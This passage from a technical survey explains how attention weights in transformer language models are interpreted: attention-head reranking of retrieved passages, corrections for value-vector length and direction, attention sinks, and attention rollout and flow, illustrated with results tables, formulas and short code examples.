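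Tran and colleagues used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 that a search model found similar to the question. They kept the 8 best heads of each model and compared the methods on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from fields such as medicine and finance. They applied the same calibration to every method.

| Model | First search | All heads | QR heads | CoRe heads |
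|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.1 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 49.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

CoRe heads had the best average for every model, but improved on the first search by at most 3.3 points. On finding duplicate questions, every attention method did worse than the first search, which scored 86.7. With Qwen3 4B, QR heads scored only 61.0 and CoRe heads 81.2. Part of the problem was that the prompt was for finding information relevant to the question, while the task was to find the same question in other words. A head's relevance scores therefore depend on the instruction as well as on the two texts.

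The advantage of contrastive selection may also depend on the test. In a later comparison on 11 tasks, using Qwen3 4B and candidates from a keyword search, QR heads averaged 44.7 and CoRe heads averaged 44.3.

Both methods work with few heads because the strong ones largely duplicate each other. In Qwen3 4B, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026, *RE3RANK*) found that the head they ranked first placed 55 percent of the relevant passages among its top three. The other strong heads found only about 9 percent of the passages it missed, whereas an equally accurate head with independent errors would have found about 55 percent. Agreement among several such heads is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

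### Training the heads to rank

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 4B to make its QR heads attend more to relevant passages. Across four datasets, the share of relevant passages in the top three rose from 50.3 to 56.6 percent.

Li and colleagues note that attention sinks in the instructions can affect the passages' scores. During training, they rescale the scores for each question to run from 0 to 8. The top-ranked passage then scores 8 even if no passage answers the question, so the rescaled scores show only how the passages rank.

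Another weakness is that, with 40 candidates in the prompt, those in the middle tend to receive nearly the same attention, which makes them hard to rank. To address this, *HeadRank* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) starts with the contrastive score and lowers it for heads that spread their attention thinly. It then trains the model on pairs of passages that differ by one grade of relevance. The training rewards a higher score for the more relevant passage and larger differences among the middle candidates, and penalises moving far from the original scores.

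Training used only 211 search queries, though these gave at least 91,000 pairs. On the 11 tasks, HeadRank averaged 46.7 with Qwen3 4B, compared with 44.9 when the same model wrote out a ranking and 40.1 for all heads without training. Of the relevant passages that started in the middle of the list, 57 percent moved into the top quarter, compared with 14 percent of the irrelevant ones.

In Re3Rank (Yan and colleagues, November 2026), one model reads the question and the passages and writes out its reasoning. A second model reads all of this, and two of its heads score each passage by the attention it receives from the reasoning instead of from the question. The reasoning can include facts that the question omits, such as the author's name when the question asks where a certain book's author was born.

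With 4-billion-parameter models, Re3Rank averaged 82.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 79.1 for Li and colleagues' ranker and 70.3 for the first search. The gain from the reasoning was smaller in a more controlled comparison. Attending from the reasoning instead of the question raised the average from 76.1 to 77.5 without training and from 80.3 to 82.2 with training. Training added more than four points whether the model attended from the reasoning or the question.

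These gains make the weights less useful for explaining an ordinary model. Only 5 of the 8 heads that HeadRank selected in Qwen3 4B before training were still among the best 8 afterwards, and in the smallest model only 2 were. HeadRank's attention weights describe a model trained to give relevant passages high weights, not the original Qwen3 model. Re3Rank uses attention from words that a model wrote after reading the passages, so the weights no longer show how the user's own words relate to the document.

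### Which words in a passage stand out

Wang and colleagues show HeadRank's word-level scores for the search "famous computer scientists disappeared at sea". The only relevant article is about Jim Gray, a computer scientist who was lost at sea in 2007. The keyword search ranked it fourth, below general pages about computer scientists. HeadRank ranked it first, with its attention concentrated very strongly on the word "sea". The all-heads method ranked it second, behind an article about a missing English schoolgirl, which matches "disappeared" but neither of the other two conditions.

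The highlighted word, "sea", is a sensible one, and it sets Gray's article apart from the general pages. But "sea" also appears in the search, so the example doesn't show whether the heads matched the meaning of "lost at sea" with "disappeared at sea" or only matched the repeated word. Tian, Mo and colleagues report in *ReAttn* that attention-based rerankers concentrate on a few tokens and tend to overrate phrases that resemble the question's wording. Replacing "sea" with "ocean" in the article would be a simple way to test which explanation is right.

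Another example can't be explained by repeated words alone. For the false claim "Jeb Bush's mother is Laura Bush", HeadRank's top passage describes him as the second son of former president George H. W. Bush, and attention is highest around "second son of". Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads follow the family relation. One passage isn't much evidence for a general rule, and this one names his father, while the claim is about his mother.

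In two other examples, the highest weight in a biography falls on the full stop at the end of a sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads confirm the person's role there after processing the description. This is possible because the vector at a full stop can contain information from the whole sentence. But the full stop could also be an attention sink. The highlighting looks the same in both cases, and the full stop itself would not make the passage relevant in either.

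The colours also can't be compared between passages. For a question about Lady Godiva, "Countess" scores 100 in the useful article and "Godiva" scores 100 in an article about an unrelated film, which suggests that scores are scaled separately within each passage. A dark word received more attention than the lighter words in its passage, but the passage as a whole may have received very little.

### Whether the answer depends on the passage

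A good ranking shows that the heads track relevance, but not that the model used the passage to answer. Tran and colleagues found that removing the second half of the layers left the rankings from CoRe heads almost unchanged. For Llama 3.1 8B this result was guaranteed, because all eight heads are in the first half and later layers can't affect earlier ones. The heads would rank the passages the same way whatever answer the rest of the model produced.

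Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can locate evidence without using it well. In a test of claims about books, QR heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model placed 95 percent of the relevant chapters in the top five, but the model's accuracy was only 24 percent when it was given those five chapters. A 70-billion-parameter model found 98 percent of the relevant chapters and reached 74 percent accuracy.

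Ablation gives more direct evidence. In *CAFE*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) blocked attention between chosen parts of a prompt and measured how often Llama 3.1 8B's output contained the correct answer. The questions required combining two passages, and the prompts, which were up to 8,000 tokens long, also contained irrelevant passages.

| Attention blocked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60.5% |
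| From the question to the first relevant passage | 48.0% |
| From the question to the second relevant passage | 42.0% |
| From the question to both relevant passages | 29.5% |
| From the question to two irrelevant passages | 59.5% |
| From the second relevant passage to the first | 60.0% |
| No documents in the prompt | 23.0% |

Blocking attention from the question to both relevant passages removed most of the benefit of having the documents. Blocking attention to two irrelevant passages instead made almost no difference, so disturbing the prompt does not by itself explain the drop. Blocking attention between the two relevant passages also had little effect, so the model seems to combine them only after it processes the question.

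This is good evidence that attention from questions to relevant passages matters for answers in general. It is weaker evidence about the selected heads, because Peng and colleagues did not limit the block to them. It also doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage for any particular answer. The model answered 23 percent of the questions correctly without documents, and on those questions retrieval heads could still attend strongly to the relevant passage even though the model didn't need it.

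Zhang and colleagues did disable particular heads. When they removed the top 32 QR heads from Llama 3.1 8B, about 3 percent of the total, the model failed the haystack test almost completely. Removing the top 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though Wu and colleagues' method had selected those heads using the same test. The model evidently needs at least some QR heads to find and repeat a hidden sentence. But disabling a head stops everything it does at every position, including work unrelated to the passage, and repeating a hidden sentence is simpler than answering most questions.

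The result also came after the heads were selected. Wang and colleagues describe QR heads as chosen through causal intervention, but Zhang and colleagues chose them by attention weights alone. A head was selected because it attends to relevant text, and its effect on answers has to be tested separately.

To test whether a particular answer depended on a passage, a user can block attention from the question and answer tokens to that passage in the same prompt and check whether the probability of the answer falls. Blocking an irrelevant passage of similar length gives a baseline. Repeating this for every passage is slow, so some methods learn to predict the effect from the attention weights.

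## Correcting the weights for what each token contributes

An attention weight is a multiplier, so what a token adds to a head's output also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this explicit by writing a head's output at position i as a sum over tokens:

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

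Here x<sub>j</sub> is the vector at position j before the attention step. W<sub>V</sub> and b<sub>V</sub> turn it into a value vector, and W<sub>O</sub> is the head's part of the learned matrix that combines the heads' outputs. The vector f(x<sub>j</sub>) is what the head would add if token j had all the weight. When this vector is very short, token j adds almost nothing, even with a large weight.

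Suppose the head that reads "the cat slept" has the same weights as before but these transformed vectors:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight × vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.665 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.0665, 0) | 0.07 |
| slept | 0.245 | (2, 0) | (0.49, 0) | 0.49 |
| the | 0.090 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.27) | 0.27 |
| Output | 1.000 | | (0.4235, 0.27) | 0.50 |

"Cat" has two thirds of the weight, but it adds about a seventh as much as "slept" and less than "the".

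### Weighting by length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the length in the last column, ‖αf(x)‖. They tested this on the smaller BERT with 992 Wikipedia sequences. The correction changes the tokens' relative weights only if the transformed vectors in a head differ in length. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22 percent of the mean, and in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

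For some tokens, larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors, so the two offset each other. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so an ordinary word's weight barely predicts the length of its vector.

The lengths also depend on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and its vector's length, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are short, which a table of weights doesn't show.

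This gives the length correction a general preference for rare words, which may account for some of its success. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) includes a comparison with a crude method that ranks words by the length of their input embeddings and ignores everything the model does with them. Deleting the words this method ranked highest lowered Llama 2's probability for its own verdict on a film review by 0.299 on average. Deleting words in random order lowered it by 0.256, and three gradient methods did worse than random, at 0.216 to 0.236.

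### Checking the correction on translations

Human word alignments provide an independent check in translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English transformers and aligned each English word with the German word that had either the most attention weight or, after the correction, the longest vector. The table gives each method's alignment error rate in its best layer. A rate of 0 means perfect agreement with the human alignments.

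| Attention row used for an English word | By weight | By length |
|---|---|---|
| The row that predicts the word | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The row at the word itself | 29.8 | 25.0 |

The correction helps in both cases, partly because the end-of-sentence token had large weights and short vectors. The corrected attention scored between two standard alignment programs, which scored 28.4 and 21.0. These are averages over five training runs, and the uncorrected score of 29.8 had a standard deviation of 3.7.

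The choice of row mattered about three times as much as the correction for length, which cannot fix a table whose rows are labeled with the wrong words. After reading "a", the translator attends in its early layers to "ein", the German for "a", and in later layers to "Schüler", the German for "student", the word it is about to write.

To combine several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's weighted vectors across heads and take the length of the sum. Adding the lengths instead would overstate the token's effect whenever those vectors point in different directions.

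### Accounting for direction

Vectors from different tokens can cancel too, and a length can't show this. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, a paper at ICML, measure how far each token's weighted vector reaches in the direction of the output o<sub>i</sub>:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=\alpha_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos\bigl(o_i,f(x_j)\bigr)$$

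The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to the output, and the cosine similarity between the two. In the example they are:

| Token | Weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.665 | 0.20 | −0.84 | −0.11 |
| slept | 0.245 | 3.98 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.090 | 5.97 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The contributions sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. "Cat" has the largest weight and slightly opposes the output.

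The calculation takes a few lines once a hook has saved the head's value vectors:

```python
f = values @ W_o.T                   # transformed vectors, one per token
parts = weights[:, None] * f         # weights: one row of the attention table
out = parts.sum(dim=0)
lengths = parts.norm(dim=-1)
contributions = parts @ out / (out @ out)
```

`W_o` holds the columns of the output matrix that belong to the head. Replacing `out` with the sum over all heads in the layer makes the heads comparable, because the contributions of all tokens in all heads then sum to one. If a head adds little to the layer, all its tokens get small contributions, even though its attention weights still sum to one.

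### Testing contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone compared contribution weights with plain attention weights and two versions of the length correction, using Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For each head, they averaged a token's score over all later positions. They then set the transformed vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. More damage is better when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed (a version of comprehensiveness), and less is better when the lowest-scoring tokens are zeroed (a version of sufficiency).

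On a set of mathematics problems, contribution weights did best for every model and every share of tokens removed, and plain attention weights generally did worst. The order was similar on ordinary web text. When Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens across all layers together, the results were less stable, and contribution weights did best in most cases rather than all. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where the model stayed accurate through more removals when they used contribution weights to choose which tokens to remove.

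These tests remove vectors inside the model and leave the text intact, which avoids some of the known flaws of deleting words. They don't test the sign of each token's contribution, because Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by the absolute size of their contributions.

Correcting attention weights for length alone leaves out direction, which mattered more. For tokens after the first in Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weight alone accounted for 45 percent of the variance in contributions. Multiplying it by relative length raised this to 58 percent, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83 percent. These figures show how much is lost by leaving out a factor, but not whether the contribution is the right measure, because it is defined as the product of the weight, relative length and cosine.

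Contributions also describe only the attention step. According to Abbasi and colleagues, a 2021 follow-up by Kobayashi's group added the residual connection and found that a position's own content usually outweighs what attention brings in. A later method, DecompX, also splits the feed-forward part among the tokens and carries the separate vectors from layer to layer. On film reviews classified by BERT, masking the words DecompX ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.574, compared with 0.367 for the best gradient method and 0.245 for random order. DecompX was built for BERT-like models, and Abbasi and colleagues could not apply it to Llama 2.

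### Tokens with much weight and little content

Cunningham and Cirone excluded from their main test any token whose vector was almost parallel to that of the start token, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. When they allowed these tokens to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once. At face value, this result favours attention weights, since a good measure should find tokens whose removal does damage. Cunningham and Cirone treat it as a distortion because the excluded tokens carry no meaning. Excluding them makes sense for finding out which words a model used, but the collapse shows that the model needs these tokens for something.

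Some tokens are attention sinks. The separator token, for example, receives more than half of the attention weight in BERT's layers 6 to 10. It occurs twice in a typical text of 128 tokens, so it would receive only 1/64, or about 1.6 percent, if attention were spread evenly.

Clark and colleagues concluded that a head probably attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply, as the direct-object head does for words that aren't nouns. If the separator instead collected information about a whole passage for other positions to read, its own attention should spread over the passage, but separators give more than 90 percent of their weight to themselves and each other. Clark and colleagues also calculated how strongly BERT's training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where the separator begins to attract a lot of weight, the gradients for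 attention to the separator are close to zero.

The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found fit this explanation. After the length correction, the separator's large share mostly disappears. It also disappears under effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that can't affect the output.

The gradients are easy to overinterpret, though. Each one measures the effect of changing the separator's weight while all other weights stay fixed. In a running model the weights must sum to one, so taking weight from the separator gives it to other tokens, whose vectors are longer. A sink can therefore have a gradient near zero even when removing it would harm the model.

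In GPT-style models, the sink is usually the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give it at least 0.8 of their weight on average. In Llama 3.1, these made up 46 percent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent in the 70-billion model and 78 percent in the 405-billion model.

Correcting the weights greatly reduces the first token's share. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the attention weight on average. Weighting by length lowers this to 0.159, and the token's average contribution is 0.142. Cunningham and Cirone report the same three numbers for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one set may be a copying error. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the corresponding numbers are 0.632, 0.147 and 0.243.

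### How a token becomes a sink

The meaning of the first token hardly matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary token first in the input to seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the tokens developed the extremely large internal values that usually accompany a sink.

A causal mask allows the first token to attend only to itself, so each attention step transforms it in the same way whatever text follows. This transformation moves the token's vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward step amplifies, making a few entries extremely large. The model normalises every vector before the next attention step, and these entries dominate the result. Any first token therefore ends up with nearly the same vector, and so nearly the same key. Many heads learn queries that match this key better than they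 match the keys of ordinary words.

In Llama 2, the first token's attention weight and the length of its vector both jump at around layer 2, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026). The vector is long only before normalisation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are unusually short, and that it gets more attention than other tokens because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

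Full stops and line breaks can become sinks in the same way, since in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves. Sinks can also form late. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters in which the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 became sinks only at layer 22. These late sinks were weak or absent in small base models and became more prominent after training on a lot of mathematics. Excluding only the first token from a heat map is therefore not always enough.

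### Unused attention

The oldest explanation for sinks is that they absorb a head's surplus attention weight. A sink then scales down the head's output. If a sink with a vector near zero were added to the three tokens of the first worked example and took 0.90 of the weight, the other weights would fall from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.0665, 0.0245 and 0.009. The head's output would point in the same direction but be a tenth as long.

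Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention needs a sink to solve one simple task. A head has to output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Because its weights sum to one, it can output zero only by putting nearly all its weight on a vector close to zero. This has to be the start token's vector, because the head needs the ordinary tokens' vectors for the average. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Attention that replaces softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

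Real heads sometimes behave like this. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest in the text. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but, on Wikipedia text, attends mostly to the first token.

The best evidence comes from giving models another way to reduce a head's output. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, some with a learned gate that could scale each head's output according to the current text. These gates cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0 to 6.4 percent, and the models predicted text equally well. Gates with a fixed setting lowered the share only to 41.3 percent. Sinks apparently let models adjust a head's output to the text when the design includes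 no other way to do so.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Qwen in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. When they capped large internal values at 100 in an ordinary model with 2 billion parameters, training failed. A model with a gate in the attention step trained successfully even with a cap of 10, and its quality fell only slightly.

### A brake on mixing

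Each attention step mixes the vectors of different positions, and after many steps the vectors could become too alike to be useful. Barbero and colleagues argue that many heads are idle because idle heads slow the mixing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the vectors at other positions much more when the start token was missing.

This account predicts more sinks in larger models, as in the Llama figures, and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, but many when they were longer. In another experiment, they always put the start token first during training and then left it out after training. The sinks vanished and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the model depended on the start token,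 but not what it used the token for, since text without a start token was also unlike anything in its training data. Models trained without a start token formed a sink at whatever token came first.

A result from Sun and colleagues is hard to fit into this account. They trained a model only on its predictions at positions 1,024 to 5,120, where the danger of too much mixing should be greatest. The share of heads with a sink fell to 8.0 percent, and the model's predictions got no worse, so the need for sinks doesn't simply grow with the length of the text. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant words when nearby ones are enough. Both accounts describe heads that limit what they take in from the rest of the text, and both are compatible with sinks as a volume control.

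Some kinds of language model don't depend on attention sinks. Diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Their sinks move between rounds, and hiding the strongest ones does little harm, according to research summarised in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

### Active suppression

Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's predictions got steadily worse as the vectors approached zero. This suggests that a sink does more than absorb unused weight, because its small value vector also affects the predictions.

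They explain this by the directions of the token vectors. The vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, while the first token's vector points slightly away from them, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. Many small weights on irrelevant words can add up to a noticeable contribution in the shared direction, and the first token's vector cancels part of it.

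In that case, a head's output is smallest when the sink's weight is still below 1. Suppose the other tokens' vectors average (1, 0) and the sink's vector is (−0.25, 0). With a weight of 0.80 on the sink, the output is 0.20 × 1 − 0.80 × 0.25 = 0. With a weight of 1, it is −0.25. Cunningham and Cirone found this pattern in Llama, though the cancellation there is only partial because the vectors aren't directly opposed.

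The experiment is good evidence that the small vectors have some function in this model. The explanation is less certain, because the change affected nearly every layer at once and could have disturbed the model in other ways. The first token's average contribution is also positive (0.142), so it adds to the layer's output on average, even though its vector tends to oppose those of the other tokens.

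### Sinks that carry information

A column of high weights can also mean that many positions are copying something from the same token. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a transformer for images. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. In deeper layers, others had vectors of normal length and added nearly the same content to every position, but the two kinds look identical in a picture of the weights.

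Zeroing the value vectors made little difference for the first kind, but replacing them with ordinary ones did a lot of damage. For the second kind, zeroing them changed the model's final vectors considerably. The first result differs from what Cunningham and Cirone found in Llama, and it isn't clear whether this is because of the type of model or because they changed so many heads at once.

In a GPT-style model that always begins with the same start token, the sink at that token carries no information about the text. The start token attends only to itself, so its vector in each layer is the same for every prompt. Full stops, line breaks and separators later in the text can attend to earlier tokens, so their vectors may carry information about it.

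### Reading a heat map that contains sinks

A large weight on an attention sink is best read as a sign that the head is doing little at that position. It is not evidence that the sink's meaning matters, even when the sink is a real word. If a model adds no start token, the first word of a question can look like the most important one in every head. A quick test is to put a line break or an unrelated word in front of the text. If most of the weight moves to the new first token, the weight did not depend on the original word.

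For any other token that stands out across many rows, the reader should compare the length of its transformed vector with those of its neighbours. If the vector is much shorter, the token is probably an idle sink. If the vector has a normal length, the token may carry content from elsewhere in the text, like the "a" that held information about Zambia in the HeadVis example. The token's attention rows in earlier layers may show where that content came from.

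As with special tokens, the sink's share should stay visible, for example in a separate column. Colouring the words by their contributions to the whole layer also helps, because a head with 0.95 of its weight on a sink will then usually look faint. Removing the start token from the prompt is a bad idea, because the model then behaves differently and the new weights describe that behaviour.

Heat maps from different models aren't directly comparable. Qiu and colleagues found strong sinks in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, and weaker ones in Qwen3-Next, which has gates. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a learned sink built into its softmax that belongs to no token. A head's weights on the tokens can therefore sum to far less than one, and rescaling them to one would hide how much weight the head put on the sink.

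## Tracing attention through the layers back to the input words

In a model's first layer, an attention weight on "waste" applies to the word itself. In later layers, the vector at that position also contains information from other words, so a weight of 0.9 there applies to the whole mixture. Correcting the weight for the vector's length or direction doesn't separate the words' contributions.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing attention weights in late layers back to the input. Both methods use only the attention weights and represent the model as a network. Each position is linked to the positions it attends to in the layer below, and the attention weight is the strength of the link.

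### Attention rollout

Rollout assumes that each link passes on a share of information equal to its weight. To allow for the residual connection, it averages each layer's table A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then multiplies the results for all L layers:

$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12 A_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

Entry R<sub>ij</sub> is the sum of the weights of all routes from input token j to position i, where a route's weight is the product of the weights of its links. Each row of R sums to one.

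Here are the tables for a model with two tokens and two layers:

| Attending position | Layer 1 | With residual | Layer 2 | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Second token | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.95) |

For the second token's position, the first token's share is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235. Most of this, 0.19, comes through the second position, which received content from the first token in layer 1. The last layer's weight on the first token is lower, at 0.1, because it covers only the direct link.

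With the attention weights from the transformers library, the calculation is short:

```python
eye = torch.eye(outputs.attentions[0].shape[-1])
rollout = eye
for layer in outputs.attentions:
    A = layer[0].mean(dim=0)                  # average over heads
    rollout = (0.5 * A + 0.5 * eye) @ rollout
scores = rollout[-1]                          # shares for the last position
```

### Attention flow

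Attention flow treats the attention weights, again averaged with the identity matrix, as the capacities of links in a network. It then finds the maximum flow from an input token to a position, which is the most that could travel between them without exceeding the capacity of any link.

In the example, the first token can send 0.05 through the first position, limited by the link in layer 2, and 0.2 through the second, limited by the link in layer 1, so its flow is 0.25. The second token can send 0.05 through the first position and 0.8 through the second, so its flow is 0.85.

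| Method | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer alone | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Rollout | 0.235 | 0.765 |
| Flow | 0.250 | 0.850 |

The two flows add up to 1.10 because the method calculates each one as if the other token sent nothing. If both tokens send at once, the total that arrives is at most 1, and the first token's share of that maximum could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25.

This ambiguity undermines a theoretical argument for flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flows are Shapley values, at least within one layer. Shapley values, from game theory, divide a result among the players who produced it, and they are the only division that meets certain fairness conditions. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) rejects this claim because a maximum flow can be divided among the tokens in more than one way.

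Flow also takes far more computation. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give d × n² steps for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 32 million steps against about a million billion. The rollout figure fits tracing a single position, whereas the code above multiplies whole tables, which takes about n³ steps per layer. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, considered flow too computationally demanding to test on large language models.

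Even rollout needs the full attention table from every layer below the last, not just the row for the predicted word, because routes can pass through any position. In models with linear attention layers, such as Qwen3.5, the product of the tables would also leave out any information those layers moved between positions.

### The first tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer with no causal mask to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", even though "cabinets" is plural. The model was right 96 percent of the time. They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word, ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared the ranking with the attention from the classification token. The table gives the average rank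 correlation over 2,000 sentences.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with ablation much better than raw attention does. But raw attention from the first layer, where the weights still refer to words, scores 0.69 against ablation, so tracing the weights through all six layers adds almost nothing over using the first layer alone. Against input gradients, the last-layer scores are 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, compared with 0.53 for raw attention from the first layer.

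The advantage nearly disappeared on an ordinary language task. When DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the final-layer correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the three rankings explains much about this model. The test used only 100 sentences, and the correlation varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

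Results on individual examples were also mixed. Rollout and flow both matched BERT's prediction of whom the hidden pronoun referred to in "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book", but only flow matched it in "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love".

Rollout has done better on some image classifiers, which also lack a causal mask. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers. They blanked out the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured the average probability left for the predicted class, so a lower score is better. Rollout scored 0.211 on a 12-layer transformer, while Grad-CAM, a gradient method, scored 0.432 to 0.525 on the other three networks. A method that masks random parts of the image thousands of times did better than both, at about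 0.1 for every network. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them out, the ranking of the networks reversed. Rollout and Grad-CAM also ran on different networks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### What the calculation assumes

Rollout gives the residual connection and the attention step equal shares in every layer. Nothing in the model guarantees this, and the result depends heavily on it. In the two-token example, the first token's share of the second position changes as follows:

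| Share given to attention | First token's share |
|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.440 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.235 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 |

Averaging the heads is another simplification, and it can obscure the pattern of one specialised head among many. It also allows routes that combine different heads, such as a grammatical head in layer 5 and a punctuation head in layer 6. Whether information takes such a route depends on whether the second head copies what the first one wrote, which the attention weights don't show.

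Rollout ignores the value vectors, so a token with a large attention weight counts in full even if its value vector is very short. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which can amplify or erase the information attention has moved to a position. Replacing the weights with vector lengths or contributions would account for the value vectors but not the feed-forward layers.

Rollout and flow scores don't show whether a word counts for or against an answer, and they aren't specific to any one answer. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's sentences, both methods gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to a later noun, "systems", although "article" supports a singular verb and "systems" a plural one. For a film review, the rollout scores are the same whether we ask why the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.9 or why it gave "positive" 0.1. To address this, some versions weight each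 attention table by gradients.

### Why all rows become alike in deep models

Multiplying the tables of many layers makes the explanations for different positions more similar, regardless of the text. In the two-token example, the first entries of the two rows differ by 0.7 in each layer's averaged table (0.9 and 0.2 in the first layer, 0.75 and 0.05 in the second). In the product of the two tables, they differ by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. After ten such layers the difference would be about 0.03, and rollout would give both positions practically the same explanation.

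Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this effect with the Dobrushin coefficient, which for rows r<sub>i</sub> of the rollout table is

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\,\max_{i,k}\sum_j\left|r_{ij}-r_{kj}\right|$$

κ is 1 if at least one pair of rows has no weight in common and 0 if all rows are identical. When κ is small, every row is provably close to the average row, so the table contains little more than one ranking of the inputs.

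Their models predicted a person's age from 72 blood measurements and other clinical variables, with one token for each variable.

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.047 |
| 11 | 0.00076 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 |

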